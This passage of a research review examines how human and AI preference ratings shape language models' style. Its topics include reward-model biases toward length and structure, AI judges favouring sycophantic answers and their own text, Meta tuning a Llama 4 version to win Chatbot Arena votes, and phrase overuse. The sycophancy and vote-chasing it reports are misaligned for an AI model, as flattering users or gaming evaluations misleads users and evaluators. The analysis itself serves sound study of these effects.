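| List-like structure | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the reward models | About 61% |
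| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Slightly below people |

The reward models copied people's preference for structure and agreed with it in about 87 per cent of individual pairs. On length, they leaned the opposite way from people. The problem with counting wins can't explain this, because a model that learned people's preferences exactly would lean the same way as people, only more consistently.

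The result for length also helps explain the figures in *AlpacaFarm*. People chose the longer answer 62 per cent of the time when models had written both answers normally, but only 34 per cent of the time when GPT-4o had lengthened one with instructions to change nothing else. Raters probably like the extra information that longer answers often contain and dislike padding. If so, their choices are sensible, but a reward model that learns from them to reward length itself does not reflect what they value.

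The preference for complex language may have a similar explanation. Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues gave higher scores to answers they considered complex. But when a plain version and a jargon-filled version had roughly the same content, people rejected the jargon in about four out of five pairs. In one example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In ordinary answers, complex language may accompany expert content, and raters may want the content rather than the language.

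The reward models were close to indifferent to jargon overall, choosing the jargon-heavy version in 47.5 per cent of pairs. Their choices bore almost no relation to people's. They disagreed with people in more than half of pairs, while choosing at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement in about 49 per cent. People disliked this kind of unusual wording, and the reward models failed to learn that dislike.

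Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these differences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. An answer was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time when only it contained a list, and 54.4 per cent of the time when only it contained jargon. Training on such pairs would do little to make a reward model penalize jargon, even though people disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers.

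This explanation fits length and vagueness less well. The choices in the training data correlated with these features about as much as people's choices in the experiment did, yet the reward models favored both features. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the Skywork choices as human preferences, but the data mixes human and AI judgments, so some of the reward models' preferences may come from AI judges.

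Across all five features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but this leaves out the difference in sign. On average, people slightly disfavored the features while the reward models favored them, so "exaggeration" is a misleading description of the overall result.

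The human verdicts on individual pairs are noisy. A unanimous vote counts as 100 per cent agreement in the paper and a two-to-one vote as 67 per cent, so three people flipping coins would average 75 per cent, or a little less if some declared ties. Raters agreed 71.9 per cent of the time on the pairs about length and 74.1 per cent on the pairs about agreeing with the user, so the majority verdicts on those pairs may often have depended on who happened to vote. The reward models' preferences differed from the majority's in 40.6 per cent of the pairs about user agreement, but even an excellent model would have trouble predicting near-random votes. The overall preference against padding is more trustworthy, because a result as far below half as 33.7 per cent is unlikely to occur by chance with about 90 pairs.

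The test of structure may have a different problem. In the paper's appendix, GPT-4o's instruction for removing structure is printed as an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used the printed instruction, the pairs differed in tone as well as structure.

Even small errors in a reward model can matter, because a small β magnifies a mistaken preference for padding just as it magnifies a preference that raters really have.

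### Do AI judges share people's tastes?

AI judges match people more closely on some features of style than on others. In *AlpacaFarm*, a pool of 13 simulated raters, built from OpenAI models with various prompts, chose the longer answer 64 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people, and the answer with a list 63 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for people. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people in 65 per cent of cases, about as often as another person did (66 per cent).

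These averages hide two differences. The AI judges often preferred whichever answer came first, so Dubois and colleagues had to randomize the order. GPT-4 with a single prompt was also much more consistent, differing from its own majority verdict 10 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people.

This consistency hid a problem with training. When people supplied the ratings, the model's win rate with human judges rose at first, then fell even as its reward kept rising. The win rate didn't fall when GPT-4 both supplied the ratings and judged the results, so a developer who relied on GPT-4 for both could have concluded that further training was harmless.

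Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three newer judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people did so about half the time. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The reward models weren't more sycophantic than people in this test, but a developer who replaced human raters with these judges would probably have trained a more sycophantic model. Later judges may behave differently.

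An AI judge may also favor probable text more strongly than people do, as Wataoka and colleagues found for most of the judges they tested. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could often recognize their own text, and that models better at this favored their own text more. The two findings may be related, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own writing. If so, an AI judge could reward a model for writing like the judge, even in ways that people find odd.

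Research on images provides a clearer case of automatic scorers favoring the typical. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs a correct but less typical image with a more typical one that contains a deliberate mistake. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Six people judged 900 pairs, and the researchers compared their choices with the scores of several automatic systems. The table shows how often each picked the correct image.

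| Judge or scorer | Animals | People in social roles | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from people's preferences between images, much as a reward model does for text. A scorer that missed the mistakes and had no preference for typical images would pick the correct image about half the time. PickScore and HPSv2 did much worse, which suggests they favored the typical image. The results for ImageReward and GPT-5 are weaker evidence, because a judge could score close to 50 per cent just by missing small mistakes. Roy and colleagues also counted ties as failures, which would lower the score of any judge that often rated both images the same.

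The people in this study chose which image matched the prompt better, not which they liked more. Their answers show that they noticed the mistakes, but they might still have preferred typical images if both images had been correct. The study therefore supports the idea that automatic scorers can favor typical content where people following instructions don't, but it provides little evidence about people's tastes and no direct evidence about wording.

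### Competing for votes on Chatbot Arena

A high rank on Chatbot Arena is good publicity, so developers have a commercial reason to appeal to its voters. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), researchers who ran the site added length and formatting (including headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry model they used to rank chatbots. Length had the largest effect, and several models changed rank after the adjustment. The votes were therefore partly related to style, although such an adjustment can also penalize a model whose answers are longer because they are more informative.

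Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how misleading a rank based on votes can be. Meta advertised the high Chatbot Arena rank of an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download. The experimental version's answers were often long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer. They also published a sample of the votes and changed their rules. When they added the downloadable version to the rankings, it placed far lower.

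The episode is good evidence that a developer can win votes with a version it wouldn't release as its standard model, but weaker evidence about which features won the votes, because the two versions may have differed in much more than style. A fair test would show voters the same answers with and without the emojis and extra enthusiasm.

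## How can ratings make a model's language stranger?

Ratings can make a model's language stranger when raters like a phrase in each answer they see and training then makes it far too common. Raters comparing two answers can't mark down a habit that shows only across thousands of answers. This could plausibly explain some of the best-known verbal habits of language models, but the evidence is incomplete. People slightly favor some overused phrases, and so do reward models. No study discussed here traces such a phrase from human ratings to a trained model that overuses it, and the most direct test, on a small open model, found no effect of preference training.

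### Why raters can't mark down repetition

The reward in RLHF, $r(x,y)$, depends on one prompt and one answer. If a phrase adds 0.3 points to an answer's score, it still adds 0.3 points the ten-thousandth time the model uses it. An editor who noticed that every article in a magazine opened with the same joke would tell the writers to stop, but a reward model scores each answer alone, so it can't penalize the model for repeating a phrase across answers.

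Suppose 1 per cent of the starting model's answers contain a phrase, and the odds that raters choose an answer are 1.37 times as high if it has the phrase. The phrase then raises an answer's score by log(1.37), or 0.315. At β = 0.1, the ideal trained model multiplies the phrase's odds by 1.37 to the tenth power, or about 23, so 19 per cent of its answers contain the phrase. At β = 0.02, nearly all of them do. This happens even though the reward model in this example makes no mistakes and every rater's choice may have been reasonable.

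Typicality bias can explain only some kinds of overuse. It makes a model's most probable wordings more frequent, so it could lead a model to overuse a common phrase. But it would also make rare words rarer, and "delve" and "goblin" became more common. Ratings could explain that increase only if raters liked the words themselves or something that tends to come with them, such as a scholarly or playful tone.

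### "Rather than" in research papers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of "rather than" in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026, all on natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes research on language models. The phrase's rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36 to 94 per cent.

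The researchers don't know how much of each 2026 paper an AI system wrote, so they also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

| Writer | Titles and abstracts from 2019 | Titles and abstracts from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
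| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

Three Claude models, tested on fewer papers, used "rather than" between 0.7 and 1.2 times per 1,000 words. Recent models from two companies therefore share the habit, but GPT-4o, from 2024, didn't have it. Zamaraeva and colleagues used Claude to help draft their paper, then cut ten uses of the phrase that it had introduced.

They searched four preference datasets to find out whether raters reward the phrase, and estimated how its presence changed an answer's odds of winning, adjusting for length. They did the same for related phrases. The last column of the table compares each phrase's rate in the 2026 papers with its rate in 2019, using raw counts.

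| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | Rate in 2026 papers relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 7.4 times |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 | 4.1 times |
| "not only … but" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.5 times |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.3 times |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.6 times |

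An odds ratio of 1.37 means that an answer containing "rather than" beats an equally long answer without it about 58 per cent of the time. A ratio of 1.24 gives 55 per cent. The AI judges showed little preference either way.

These figures are correlations that control only for length. An answer that weighs two options will often contain "rather than", and raters may like the comparison more than the phrase itself.

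The table also includes results that don't fit the theory that raters' tastes drove the rise. HelpSteer3's raters favored "instead of" slightly more than "rather than", yet "instead of" became less common in papers. Both people and AI judges favored "not only … but", which rose by only 50%. The preferences in these datasets therefore don't predict well which phrases spread. But they come from general assistant tasks, and companies' private data on scientific writing could look different.

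### Do reward models like the phrase itself?

Zamaraeva and colleagues ran a more controlled test on four open reward models. They took 424 sentences from the papers and scored each one with and without its "rather than" clause. To give an invented example, "The model learns from pairs rather than single answers" would become "The model learns from pairs". Keeping the clause raised the average score by 0.83 to 2.46 points, depending on the reward model.

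Reward models often score longer text higher, so the researchers also replaced each clause with one of about the same length that drew no contrast, such as "that raters compared earlier". The replacement produced 54 to 70 per cent of the original clause's gain in score, so most of the apparent preference for "rather than" was a preference for longer text. But the original sentences still scored 0.26 to 1.13 points higher on average, and 67 to 71 per cent of them outscored their replacements. Differences in how positive the sentences sounded didn't explain the gap.

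This is good evidence that something in the clauses besides length raised these reward models' scores. It's weaker evidence that the contrast did, because researchers wrote the original clauses to make a point, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacements to fill a space, so the originals may have had better content. The four reward models also belong to one family, and on the 90 sentences from 2019 papers, only two of them clearly scored the original higher.

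### Which uses annoy readers?

Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of "rather than" without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. The first marked 1.6 per cent of the uses from 2019 and 11.5 per cent of those from 2026. The second marked none from 2019 and 8.3 per cent from 2026. One marked 91 uses in total and the other 66, with only 19 in common.

A phrase can annoy readers of many papers even if each use rarely does. If each use has an 11.5 per cent chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six uses has a $1 - 0.885^6$, or 52 per cent, chance of annoying that reader at least once. Applying this formula to the actual counts, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 per cent of the 2026 papers would annoy the first reader at least once, and 42 per cent would annoy the second. The estimates for 2019 are about 1 per cent or less. A rater who sees the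 phrase once will probably find nothing wrong with it, but a reader of the whole paper may well be annoyed.

The labels don't show that repetition itself annoys people, since the two readers judged one use at a time. A second "rather than" nearby made no consistent difference. The way a sentence treated the option it rejected mattered more. Annoying uses tended to praise one option and disparage the other, and other readers more often judged the rejected option to be a straw man, a position that no competent researcher would hold. The first reader also disliked uses that disclaimed a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Both readers knew the hypothesis and expected the 2026 uses to bother them more, which may have made them more sensitive to the phrase overall.

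Overuse seems to have led readers to associate "rather than" with language models. Two other researchers guessed whether short passages came from a person or a language model. When a passage from 2019, before ChatGPT, contained "rather than", they leaned toward a language model 41 and 24 per cent of the time, compared with 21 and 11 per cent when it contained no such contrast. Neither could tell GPT-written passages from the 2019 ones better than chance. Raters judging a phrase before it became common couldn't have taken this drawback into account.

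### Evidence against preference training as the cause

If preference training caused the overuse, a model should use the phrase more often after that training than before it. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked this with Tülu 3 8B, an open model with a released copy from each training stage. Each copy wrote papers from the same titles and abstracts, and the table shows how often each one used "rather than" per 1,000 words.

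| Titles and abstracts | Original authors | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning with automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 papers from 2019 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 46 papers from 2026 | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Preference training with DPO didn't produce the predicted rise in the phrase's use. The rate doubled for the 2019 papers but halved for the 2026 papers, and the final model used the phrase no more than the SFT model did. No other test in the study follows a single model through its training, so this result deserves at least as much weight as the odds ratios.

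The test is still inconclusive. The model's papers were short, and each stage produced only about two dozen uses of the phrase. The preferences also came from GPT-4o, which favored "rather than" with an odds ratio of only 1.09, so the test provides little evidence about training on people's choices, where the ratios were 1.24 and 1.37. Running DPO on the same SFT model with the HelpSteer3 pairs would be a better test.

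GPT-4o's own writing also counts against a simple version of the theory. OpenAI presumably trained it on ratings too, yet it used the phrase no more often than writers did in 2019. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that the cause lies in the preference data and training goals of the commercial models that use the phrase heavily. They call their evidence indirect and say a further test would need a model that has the habit and a known training history. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because one can always say a model without the habit had different data.

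Training a model to be honest could also encourage "rather than" and "not X but Y", even if no rater liked these phrases. UltraFeedback gave models randomly chosen instructions, such as to be helpful or to be honest, so a difference in wording between the two groups is an effect of the instruction. Models told to be honest had 1.15 times the odds of using "rather than" and 1.34 times the odds of using "not X but Y", compared with models told to be helpful. The effect on "rather than" was small, though, and the models date from 2023. An instruction to state a level of confidence multiplied the odds of "rather than" by 0.85, so a general push toward caution can't be the whole explanation.

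### "Delve" and the words that replaced it

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had recently become more common in scientific abstracts. "Delves" rose most steeply, from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. ChatGPT-3.5 used it 183 times per million words in abstracts it wrote for the study.

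They found that the 21 words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text is probably not the source. They also measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT. The base model predicted ChatGPT's abstracts slightly worse than the human ones (a surprisal of 1.633 per word against 1.616, where lower is better), but the chat version predicted them clearly better (0.886 against 1.051). Something in the later training had moved Llama closer to ChatGPT's style, but this comparison can't show whether it was SFT or RLHF, or whether the change involved the 21 words in particular.

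The researchers therefore asked 201 participants in India to compare pairs of abstracts on the same research, one with several of the overused words and one without. The 607 usable ratings showed no clear preference overall. When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, though, participants chose the other version about 58 per cent of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with the overused words very slightly more often, a difference well within the range of chance.

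Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They also forced ChatGPT to use words such as "surpasses", which didn't always fit the research and may have made the abstracts read badly.

They avoided this problem in a second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue thousands of PubMed abstracts, and listed the words the tuned version used more often. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, and the researchers picked pairs of similar length that differed most in how many of the listed words they contained. They discarded every version containing "delve" or any of the other 20 words from the first study.

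This time they recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that technology companies often hire. After they removed careless participants, 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4 per cent of the time.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance test they report for it compares the share with zero, when it should be compared with 50 per cent. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4 per cent is only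 about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The researchers also chose pairs with unusually large differences in wording, so the preference would probably be smaller in ordinary training data. Participants also seem to have disliked "nuanced", the word that had risen most. When the wordier version contained it, they chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data. A small β could turn a 52:48 preference into a large rise in a word's use, but it can't produce an eightyfold rise in "nuanced" if raters disliked the word. The people whose ratings trained Llama may have felt differently, since they probably made their choices before the word became associated with AI.

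Juzek and Ward attribute the change in Llama's vocabulary mainly to preference training, arguing that instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse. But a model can pick up a favorite word by imitating examples that contain it, and the two versions of Llama differ in SFT as well as in preference training.

A popular explanation for "delve" is the raters' own variety of English. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that companies had hired raters in Africa and that the word is more common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 words in a collection of Englishes from around the world and found no variety in which the words were especially common. But most varieties have only about a million words in that collection, and "delve" occurs only one to four times per million words in ordinary text, so the search could easily have missed a real difference.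 The second experiment doesn't support Hern's explanation either, because it had no comparison group from elsewhere and didn't include "delve".

Other explanations are also speculative so far. Raters in a hurry may treat scholarly words as a sign of quality, or younger raters may prefer words that were already becoming more common. Neither experiment varied time pressure or compared age groups.

Newer models overuse different words. When GPT-4o-mini was given the same task as ChatGPT-3.5, with slightly different instructions, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. OpenAI may have acted against "delve", or raters may have tired of it, but the change in instructions could also have contributed.

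### OpenAI's goblins

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a particular reward. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase after GPT-5.4 was larger. Most mentions were in metaphors, where a single goblin could be harmless or even charming.

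Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. These figures alone don't show that the reward was responsible, because the personality's instructions to use playful language might have been enough to produce the mentions.

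OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favored answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked. OpenAI doesn't say how large the advantage was, or whether people, an AI judge or something else supplied the reward. The episode is good evidence that rewarding a style can teach a model an odd word, but without knowing where the reward came from, we can't treat it as evidence about raters' tastes.

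It also shows that a reward can change answers to prompts where it wasn't applied, which the formula for the ideal trained model doesn't predict. OpenAI used the Nerdy reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. This can happen because the same model produces both kinds of answer.

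The habit could then pass to later models. Developers often reuse a model's answers as SFT examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before discovering the cause.

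A weak preference can make a phrase much more common when each model is trained on the previous model's answers. Suppose a phrase starts in 1 per cent of answers, and a judge favors it with an odds ratio of 1.09, as GPT-4o did for "rather than". With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, one round of preference training raises its share to about 2 per cent. If the next model learns from those answers and then gets the same preference training, the share rises to 5 per cent, and a third round brings it to 12 per cent. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far each model drifts from its own starting point, which already includes the increase from earlier rounds.

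OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It doesn't report training a model that differed only in the reward or only in the reused examples, so we can't tell from its account how much each contributed.

### Em dashes

Many people treat frequent em dashes as a sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models from five companies to write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, and counted the dashes. The models then wrote the essays again, this time told to use plain prose without headings, lists or other formatting. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

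| Model | Company | No restrictions | Plain prose only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Some of these models therefore use more em dashes than a typical writer, while others use fewer or none.

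Freeburg argues that models pick up the habit from Markdown, which formats plain text with dashes and other symbols for lists and dividing lines. In Freeburg's account, RLHF then strengthens the habit because raters like precise, well-organized prose. The paper contains no ratings, preference pairs or reward-model scores, so its claim about raters is a conjecture. Freeburg also uses "RLHF" to mean everything developers do after pretraining, including SFT.

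The only comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version goes against the conjecture. Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before instruction tuning and none afterward. The base figure comes from only four dashes, but nothing here suggests that tuning made them more common. Freeburg takes the result to mean that Meta's training suppressed em dashes while other companies' training encouraged them. That could be true, but checking it for OpenAI and Anthropic would require their base models, which aren't public.

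The differences between models suggest that each company's methods matter. A taste shared by raters everywhere would be a poor explanation for why Llama uses no em dashes, or why OpenAI's rate fell from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Researchers could easily test the role of raters by counting em dashes in HelpSteer2's chosen and rejected answers and adjusting for length, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did for "rather than".

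### AI judges and literary nonsense

AI judges could make a model's writing strange in a more obvious way. The German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently rated "pseudo-literary" nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on, according to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). If a developer used such a model to judge fiction during training, the trained model could learn to write impressive-sounding nonsense.

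Heilig's finding is about the judges and doesn't show that any company has trained a model this way. It's also hard to reconcile with evidence that many AI judges favor predictable text, unless literary-sounding nonsense is more predictable to a language model than it seems to a person. Measuring the log-likelihood of his test passages would help check this.

A developer who used the same AI judge for training and evaluation could miss the problem, much as GPT-4 failed to detect overtraining in *AlpacaFarm*. Human raters would be more likely to catch it, because a reader can recognize nonsense in a single story.

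## Whose language do raters treat as unusual?

Readers differ in what language they find unusual, but a standard reward model gives each answer one score for everybody. Reward models have scored answers lower after a program rewrote them in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. Results were mixed for AAL texts that people had produced. There is less evidence about raters. The studies discussed here measured whether people found dialect offensive, or which values and models they preferred. They did not test whether people would choose an answer in standard English over the same answer in a dialect.

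### African American Language in reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 open reward models scored texts in AAL and in White Mainstream English (WME), the paper's name for the variety Americans usually treat as standard. The researchers started with RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, and removed examples containing code, because rewriting code as dialect could break it. This left 1,843 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

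A program then rewrote all three texts. Ten rules changed the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and ten more changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. In earlier projects, AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule at least 91.4 per cent accurate. They had rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

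The researchers also used 2,365 texts that people had written or spoken in AAL, mostly tweets, each with a human translation into WME. These texts had no prompts, so the reward models scored them as answers to an empty prompt.

All 17 reward models predicted the preference labels less accurately when the program had rewritten the texts in AAL. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In the iPhone example, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in WME, but scored the answer above the refusal in AAL.

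Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions' scores directly. The table shows the average gap in standard deviations, where a positive number means WME scored higher.

| Texts compared | Models scoring WME higher | Models scoring AAL higher | No clear difference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by a program | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Produced by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.07 |
| Rewritten answers to WME prompts | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
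| Rewritten answers to AAL prompts | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The last two rows show that the user's dialect made little difference. Training a language model with these reward models would encourage it to answer in WME even when the user wrote in AAL.

The disagreement between the first two rows may come from the quality of the rewriting. In the published examples, "inclusive" becomes "inclusify" and "each other" becomes "eat otha", which look more like errors than dialect. A reward model that penalized garbled spelling would score such texts lower even if it treated real AAL fairly. Scores from an automatic dialect classifier support this explanation. The rewritten answers, which were penalized most consistently, had an average AAL score of only 0.10, up from 0.06 before rewriting, while the texts produced by people averaged 0.39.

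The texts written by people aren't an ideal test either, because they are tweets without prompts, which these reward models don't usually score. The type of reward model also seems to matter. Five of the 17 were language models trained with DPO, whose scores measure how much more probable a text became during training. Four of these five scored AAL higher, including the three with the largest gaps in its favor. Of the 12 ordinary reward models, five scored AAL higher, five scored it lower, and two showed no clear difference.

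The study is good evidence that reward models give lower scores to this kind of rewritten text, but weaker evidence of how they score African American Language (AAL) as its speakers write it. A better test would use prompts and answers written by AAL speakers, as Mire and colleagues suggest.

### What the reward models can't tell us about raters

No rater judged the rewritten answers. Mire and colleagues assumed that the original preferences would still hold after translation, but an AAL speaker might choose differently between two answers in AAL. Some of the original preferences didn't come from people, because for some pairs RewardBench automatically chose the answer from the stronger of two language models. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the reward models' rankings changed with the dialect, which is a fault if the meaning stayed the same, but it doesn't show that raters have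 the same fault.

A reward model can also acquire this tendency without learning directly from human raters. One of the 17 learned its preferences only from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. It still had the third-largest gap in favor of WME on the rewritten texts, at 0.93 standard deviations, though it had no clear preference on the texts produced by people. As with Olmo 3, human raters could still have influenced it indirectly, through GPT-4.

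Mire and colleagues suggest that the lack of AAL in preference data is part of the cause. Where they could identify a reward model's training data, the dialect classifier gave that data an average AAL score between 0.05 and 0.08. A reward model trained on very little text in a dialect has to score it using what it learned from other text. If answers with misspellings usually lost in its training data, it might treat AAL spellings as mistakes, even if no rater ever rejected an answer for being in AAL.

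It's also unclear what AAL speakers want from an assistant. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. A rater who picks the WME answer may therefore have nothing against AAL but find it out of place from a machine. AAL speakers differ on this, so a reward that always favored AAL replies to AAL prompts would also disappoint some of them.

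Other varieties of English raise the same problem. Mire and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Ryan, Held and Yang found that preference training affected several of the world's Englishes unequally, and Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed worse with some dialects. Both studies looked at trained models, so they don't show how much the raters contributed to these differences.

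### Raters' beliefs and their reactions to dialect

Research on offensive language provides more direct evidence about people. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked Americans to rate how offensive and how racist social-media posts were, and surveyed the raters' politics and beliefs. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in AAL and contained no swearing or prejudice. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, about half of them in AAL.

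The researchers expected white raters, conservatives and people who believe in a single "correct" English to judge AAL posts more harshly. In the first study, none of these characteristics predicted how offensive people found the posts, and Black and white raters didn't differ clearly. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call the AAL posts racist, but the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings.

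In the second study, conservatives rated AAL posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and people with traditional values found them more offensive. However, the AAL posts in this study could contain swearing and slurs. In the first study, conservatives and traditionalists were more offended by swearing in non-AAL posts, so part of the second result may be a reaction to vulgarity. Only the first study separates reactions to dialect from reactions to vulgarity, and it used just five AAL posts.

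Together, the studies show that raters' beliefs can affect how they judge dialect, but that the effect is small and a rater's race doesn't reliably predict it. They provide little evidence about how people would compare an assistant's answers, because a rater could find dialect inoffensive and still think it unsuitable for advice about a tax return. The findings are most relevant when developers ask raters which of two answers is less harmful, since a rater who mistakes dialect for rudeness could reject a harmless answer.

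Sap and colleagues also compared their raters' judgments with scores from Perspective API, a widely used system for detecting toxic language. On AAL posts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and racism ratings was 0.14 higher for raters who believed in correct English than for those who didn't. It was 0.08 higher for white raters than for Black raters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers call this comparison a pilot, and they didn't know who had rated Perspective's training data. But it shows that an automatic score that seems neutral can be closer to some people's judgments than to others'.

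### Differences between countries and groups

Most preference datasets don't record enough about raters to compare groups. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked with 21 language models on subjects of their choice and rated up to four opening answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversies, and asked the models to keep answers within 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

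Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about the importance of creativity, diversity or a match with their own values. This suggests that people share a standard for clear prose but not for how adventurous an assistant should be, although they answered before seeing any outputs.

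The models' ranking also changed with the participants' location. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this movement is probably chance, because the ranking also varied considerably between random samples of 100 people. People in different regions also asked about different things, and the researchers could only partly adjust for this. But individuals still differed when their prompts were nearly identical, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

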